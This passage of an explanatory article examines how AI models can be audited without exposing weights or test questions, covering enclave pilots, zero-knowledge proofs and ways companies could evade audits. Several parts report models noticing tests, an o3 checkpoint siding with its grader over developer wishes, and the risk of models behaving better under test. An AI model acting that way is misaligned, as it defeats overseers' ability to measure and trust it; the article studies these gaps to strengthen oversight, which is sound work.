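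Calling the model "frontier-class" is generous. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest member of its family and had been on general release for over a year, so Google risked less by putting it in the enclave than it would have with its best model. Still, the weights were a trade secret and the questions were unpublished, unlike in 2024.

### Who still had to be trusted

Trask and colleagues accept that using an enclave still requires some trust. They say that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it, and that a user who thinks this unlikely can rely on it. This argument is sensible when the cloud provider has no stake in the test, but in the Gemini pilots the cloud provider also owned the model.

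| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic | Google |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Processor | AMD | Intel |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA software for the GPU |

Google may have been able to issue a false attestation report without Intel's help. According to the paper, Google's services signed and verified the report, so an evaluator who relies on those services is trusting Google to confirm that Google's own machine is running the agreed software. NVIDIA's software could attest to the graphics chip but not to everything running around it.

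The paper reports two more gaps. The first is that outsiders cannot confirm that the hash of the enclave's operating system belongs to the published code. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside can reproduce it. The second gap is in the model's own software. The team decided that running Gemini using only operations from public libraries would take too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed in the enclave without anyone being able to inspect it or check it against the list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

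That last gap is the most serious, because the redaction scheme was the part of the design meant to let an evaluator trust hidden code, and the pilots did not apply it in full. The claim in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore true only if Google's uninspected code and its attestation service behaved as Google said.

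None of this suggests that Google cheated, and it had little reason to. The pilots also gave good protection against accidents. Questions sent through an ordinary interface may end up in a log that somebody later uses for training, but in the pilots Google would have had to defeat its own safeguards for that to happen. An audit that regulators rely on must also withstand deliberate cheating, and the pilots offer much weaker evidence that this method can.

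The hardware also has weaknesses. Since 2025, researchers with physical access to machines have broken the protections of enclaves from the leading manufacturers. Intel and AMD have responded that these products are not meant to protect against physical attacks. That may satisfy a customer who mainly worries about remote hackers, but it is less reassuring when the machine is in the model owner's data centre. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that attestation can help with software weaknesses, since users can refuse any version with a known flaw.

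An independent cloud provider would fix much of this, as would letting evaluators check Intel's signature themselves. The cloud provider in the 2024 trial was neither the evaluator nor the model owner. But the large cloud providers are also AI companies, so Google would have to put its weights on a competitor's machine and trust the same technology it asks evaluators to trust. Its willingness to do so would be a good test of how secure it believes enclaves are.

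### Speed and scale

Trask and colleagues say the encryption reduces computing performance by less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and did not measure it in the pilots. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports somewhat larger losses of 5–7% in normal use and 11% in one test. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, so they are not independent either, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss. NVIDIA's figure looks a little optimistic, but the difference is too small to affect whether anyone uses the technology.

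Model size is a harder problem. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per weight it cannot hold a model with more than 80 billion weights. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models now have trillions. A model with two trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s for the weights alone.

Enclaves can already span several chips. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used Tinfoil's platform to run GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, across eight NVIDIA H200s. The next step is to link many machines over encrypted connections without exposing the model's design. Linking machines creates new ways for information to leak. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model even if nobody can read the messages.

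According to the 2026 paper, the main bottleneck for now is the human work of legal agreements and code review, more than computing. The paper expresses hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on evaluations of this kind between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

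### What a clean score would show

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 300 secret questions and gets no harmful answers. If the model gave harmful answers to 1% of such questions, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% would still have a 22% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 300 questions, and if users asked it a million such questions, it would give about 5,000 harmful answers.

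This calculation also depends on the 300 questions resembling what users ask. An enclave can show that nobody leaked the questions, but not that they were good ones. People who want dangerous help rephrase their requests, spread them over a long conversation or pretend to be someone else, and a list of single questions may miss these tactics. Singapore's decision to write its own questions suggests that an international benchmark may also overlook what causes harm in a particular country.

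Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. The enclave does not prevent models from detecting tests, because it hides the questions from the company but not from the model.

Testing in an enclave also does not stop a company from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues open their paper with the case of a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4. A company could do the same with 27 enclave tests if the reports stayed confidential. Preventing this requires a rule about publication in the contract or the law.

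To keep a benchmark fresh without relying on secrecy, its maintainers can also replace questions that models have seen. MLCommons keeps reserve questions for this purpose. For ordinary safety questions, an enclave mainly saves the work of writing new ones. It is much more useful when the questions are dangerous or classified, which is why Isaac and colleagues single out cybersecurity and tests by government bodies.

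### Access to the inside of the model

The Gemini pilots kept the questions secret, but the evaluators could still only ask questions and read answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and others had argued that auditors also need white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations. This would let auditors mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and retrain it to expose hidden behavior. Casper and others also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

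Demand for access persists. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, complain that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Enclaves could probably provide a good part of white-box access. Pour Demain ran vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, inside an enclave to record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. With the tool attached, encryption slowed the model by 33–38%. The tool has to turn off a shortcut that lets the processor start a long sequence of calculations with one instruction. Without that shortcut, the processor and the graphics chip exchange many more messages, and encryption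 slows each one.

The tool slowed the model more than the encryption did. In one test, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that better software could recover some of the lost time. A slowdown of about five times is tolerable for an audit, which does not have to serve millions of users.

Deciding what the evaluator may take out of the enclave is a bigger problem. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. If x contains 4,000 numbers, someone who records x and y exactly for 4,000 suitably different inputs can solve for all of W. A few thousand words of text could provide enough inputs. An evaluator who could export raw activations, such as x and y, without limit could therefore reconstruct parts of the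 model that the enclave was supposed to protect.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements without access to the raw weights, and a controlled output channel that limits how much information they can extract. For example, an evaluator might learn how strongly a model's activations indicate that it is concealing an ability, without seeing the activations themselves. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

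Approving every experiment separately would also be slow. At 28 minutes each, as in the 2024 trial, a hundred small experiments would take about 47 hours of joint meetings. To avoid this, the two sides would have to approve a whole class of experiments in advance, and the owner would have to accept that it cannot foresee every use.

An enclave can't provide most outside-the-box access. The evaluation group Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine how a company trained its model, because signs of scheming may appear during training and disappear before release. MINT Research reports that Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with whoever was grading it over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An enclave could host tests like these, but Apollo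 also wants to know how the developers responded to warning signs, which requires reading internal records and talking to staff.

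## Proving that the model in use is the one that was audited

An enclave test applies only to the model that the company put in the enclave. The company could later serve customers a different model, and they would have no easy way to tell. Researchers call this model substitution. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) compares such deception to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars behaved differently in official tests than on the road.

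The usual motive for swapping models is probably to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that charges for Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, but answers with the 70-billion version or a compressed copy. A company may also want to hide something, for example by showing auditors an unbiased model while serving users a biased one, which researchers call fairwashing.

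Customers can look for statistical signs that a provider has swapped the model. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) needs 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in fees, and takes a few minutes of computing. The main difficulty is that honest providers run the same model with different settings, which also changes the text. Any such test must therefore tolerate some variation, and a careful cheat can avoid detection by staying within that range. A firmer guarantee would require the provider to prove which model it used.

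### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The company starts by publishing a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. The simplest kind is a hash of the weights together with a long, secret random number. The company cannot later find other weights that fit the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from it. The random number stops outsiders from checking a guess at the weights by hashing it and comparing the result with the fingerprint.

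Once an evaluator has audited the committed model, the company can attach a zero-knowledge proof to any answer, showing that this model produced it. The proof must reveal nothing else about the weights. It must also be sound, meaning that the company has only a negligible chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement.

Proof systems for large language models let a verifier check billions of calculations without seeing or repeating them. Most rely on the sumcheck protocol, which suits these models because they mostly multiply tables of numbers. Each number in the resulting table is a long sum, and the protocol checks a long sum in a few short rounds.

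Suppose the company claims that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2xy add up to 12 when x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 1, 1, 4 and 6.) The company adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, s(x) = 2 + 8x. The evaluator confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 10 = 12, then picks a random x, say 5, and works out s(5) = 42. The company must now justify 42, so it sends the formula for x = 5, which is t(y) = 16 + 10y. The evaluator confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 16 + 26 = 42, picks y = 7 and gets t(7) = 86. Finally, the evaluator checks that g(5, 7) is 86.

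If the company had claimed a total of 13, it would have needed a false formula in the first round, such as 2 + 9x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value, here 47 instead of 42. The company then has to justify 47 in the next round, and the false claim carries through to the final check. Real systems pick each random number from around 2^255 possibilities, so the company has almost no chance of cheating by luck.

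Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The evaluator does very little work, but the company still has to process every term. For the final check, the company proves that the value at the random point is consistent with its commitment. It also masks the formulas with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights. For functions that are not sums or products, such as exponentials, the company instead proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

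### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a system called ZkAudit that covers both the training of a model and its audit. It uses a different proof system from sumcheck, with the same two guarantees. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment to every example in its training data.
2. It trains the model on the examples in an order set by public random numbers, and proves that it carried out each training step correctly.
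3. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
4. An outsider sends an audit question, written as a program. The company runs it on the committed data and weights, and publishes the answer with a proof.

Anyone can check the proofs, so the two sides don't need an auditor they both trust with the secrets. The system was tested on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights, and on a small recommender trained on 900,188 film ratings. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds, while checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

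| Audit | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does the recommender rank an item lower than it should? | $0.42 to within 5 percentage points, $10.59 to within 1 |
| Copyright | Does any training image resemble a given work? | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change if the inputs had been different? | $8,456 |

The censorship audit takes little computation because it uses a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, an estimate within 5 percentage points at 90% confidence needs ln(2/0.1) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 600 samples, the number the team used. The counterfactual audit takes much more computation because the company has to train the recommender twice and prove both runs.

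Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 cost with the $13 million an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. This comparison is too generous, because their recommender had only 6,040 users. The copyright audit covered 1,020 pictures of flowers at about 10 cents each, and at that price auditing a billion images would cost about $100 million.

ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), though not its weights. In the Gemini pilots, Google hid some of its model code even from evaluators it had invited, so it would probably object to publishing the architecture.

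### What full proofs cost in 2026

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives two main reasons why proofs for language models are slow. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues timed zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026). zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and the proof took 2.36 seconds to verify. At that rate, proving the inferences for 1,000 prompts one after another would take about four and a half days.

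An "inference" here is one forward pass, a single run of the model over a piece of text. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a new pass for each token. If every pass needed its own proof, proving a 300-token answer would take about 32 hours. But a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the model's prediction at every position, so one proof can check all the tokens together.

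*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to proving whole answers. Its system proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, so a 300-token answer from Gemma takes about three and a half minutes to prove. The paper says that zkLLM covers only certain components of inference. If so, a complete proof for Llama-2-7B would take longer than 388 seconds.

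Xia and colleagues list one much higher proving speed, 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, from a commercial system. That is about 37 times as fast as DeepProve, on a model more than 100 times larger. The figure comes from the vendor's blog, and Xia and colleagues still call proving the bottleneck. If the system's proofs cover as much as those of the other systems, the computation needed for proving is no longer a serious objection for medium-sized models.

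Proving how a company trained a large model is still infeasible, because the computation the proof needs grows with every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to prove only how well the finished model performs. The evaluator decides what to measure and which scores count as a pass. The evaluator reveals the test texts only after the company has committed to its weights, so the company cannot tune the model to them. The company then runs the test and proves the score.

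The proofs took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations in a single pass over 512 tokens. The team timed the operations separately on synthetic inputs and added the results, so a complete proof on a real model may take longer. Making the commitment took 124–142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would need 34–39 hours on one chip, which is practical because the company does it only once for each version.

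Unlike an enclave, zkLLMPoT reveals the test texts to the company, so an evaluator can use each set only once and a government could not use classified questions. The score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal after a dangerous request. This is easier to prove than a judgement about what the model writes, but it tests safety less directly.

For now, full proofs suit occasional checks better than live conversation. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) is meant for medical, legal and regulatory decisions, where people can wait minutes for a proof, and not for real-time chat.

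### Checking only a sample

Evaluators can reduce the time spent on proofs by demanding them for only some requests. If a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, proofs of 300 answers chosen at random have about a 95% chance of exposing it (the calculation is the same as for the 300 secret questions). At zkLLM's speed, those proofs would take about 32 hours, even if the company had answered millions of requests. The company has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the evaluators will pick. Otherwise, it could run the audited model only for those.

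In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the evaluator checks a random sample of the model's calculation. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. The company commits to all these numbers for a given prompt. The evaluator picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the company reveals the numbers and weights that feed into it to let the evaluator recalculate its number. The evaluator then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, continuing layer by layer back to the input.

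On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, but the gain in speed outweighs the increase in size.

The method works best against a company that simply runs another model, because the numbers then differ in many places. The test could tell the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version, and the team's attempts to forge the numbers failed on every one of about 3.5 million paths. But if a company found a way to cheat by falsifying a single neuron in a layer of N, one random path would have at most a 1/N chance of catching it. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the evaluator would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. The team leaves full protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

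The method is also not zero-knowledge, because each check reveals the weights that feed into the neuron. Since an evaluator needs to check many paths, the company would have to reveal many of the weights it wanted to keep secret. An evaluator with a 95% chance of checking any given neuron in a layer will, on average, see 95% of the weights that feed into that layer. Anchuri and colleagues expect that a zero-knowledge version would still be much faster than existing proofs, but they have not built one. For now, their method suits open models, where the customer's only worry is that the provider may be running something cheaper.

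### The hardware route

*Attestable Audits* replaces the proofs with attestations from secure enclaves. The design has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and attests that the compressed version came from the original.
2. **Audit.** The company and the evaluator run the test in a new enclave, which publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test.
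3. **Use.** The company loads the model into an enclave that serves customers. This enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that ties it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

The log closely resembles the registry that Bluemke and colleagues proposed in 2023. A customer who gets a harmful answer can also show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

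The team tested the design on Llama-3.1-8B using Amazon's enclaves and reported that it cost 2.2 times as much as using ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as using a GPU. The detailed prices support only the first figure.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

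The ratio of 21.7 compares the cost of the ordinary processor with that of the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Encryption accounts for very little of this, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of cores without an enclave. It cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor mainly because the team had to rent a machine twice the size. The rest of the gap arose because Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU. The overheads of 5–7% reported for GPU enclaves are a better guide to what the design would cost today, because they compare the same chip with and without encryption. The team expected a GPU version to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, which now looks pessimistic.

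Compression creates a more awkward problem, because the design lets a company audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, on the ground that the first approximates the second. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full model on the GPU, although other settings differed too. The log would correctly show that the two are related, but customers would be using a model that nobody had audited. GPU enclaves with enough memory for the full model would remove the need to compress it.

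Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the hardware approach also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. The team suggests running the audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each user can rely on the one they trust. This would make the score harder to fake, but it would also increase the risk of the model being stolen, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

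Publishing a commitment fixes the data only from that moment on, so it would not reveal whether LinkedIn had deleted rows from its log beforehand. Outsiders would need their own records to catch such deletions. For example, a user who had saved a recommended post could ask for proof that the committed log contains it.

ZkAudit does better with training data, because its proofs tie the weights to the committed examples. The company cannot train on a copyrighted picture and leave it out of the commitment. But ZkAudit allows training to start from a pretrained public model, and the proof does not cover the data used to train that model. The proof also does not protect against tampered examples.

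Even when proofs cover individual answers, a company can use a cheaper model for one request in ten and attach valid proofs to the other nine. Customers' software would have to check every answer and treat a missing proof as a failure, unless evaluators take random samples. A commitment to the weights also does not cover the rest of the service, so the company could keep the model but change the hidden instructions that come before each user's prompt, or switch off a filter that blocks dangerous answers. An enclave can cover the instructions and the filter as well if they are part of the software it attests to.

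The audit may have measured the wrong thing even when the audited model answers every request. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of safety. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly treat proofs as evidence for auditors, who must still judge whether a system complies with the law.

Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and that software detected when a test was under way. A proof that the software was identical in both settings would have been valid, but it would not have revealed that the cars behaved differently during tests. The same would be true of a language model that behaves better when it detects a test.
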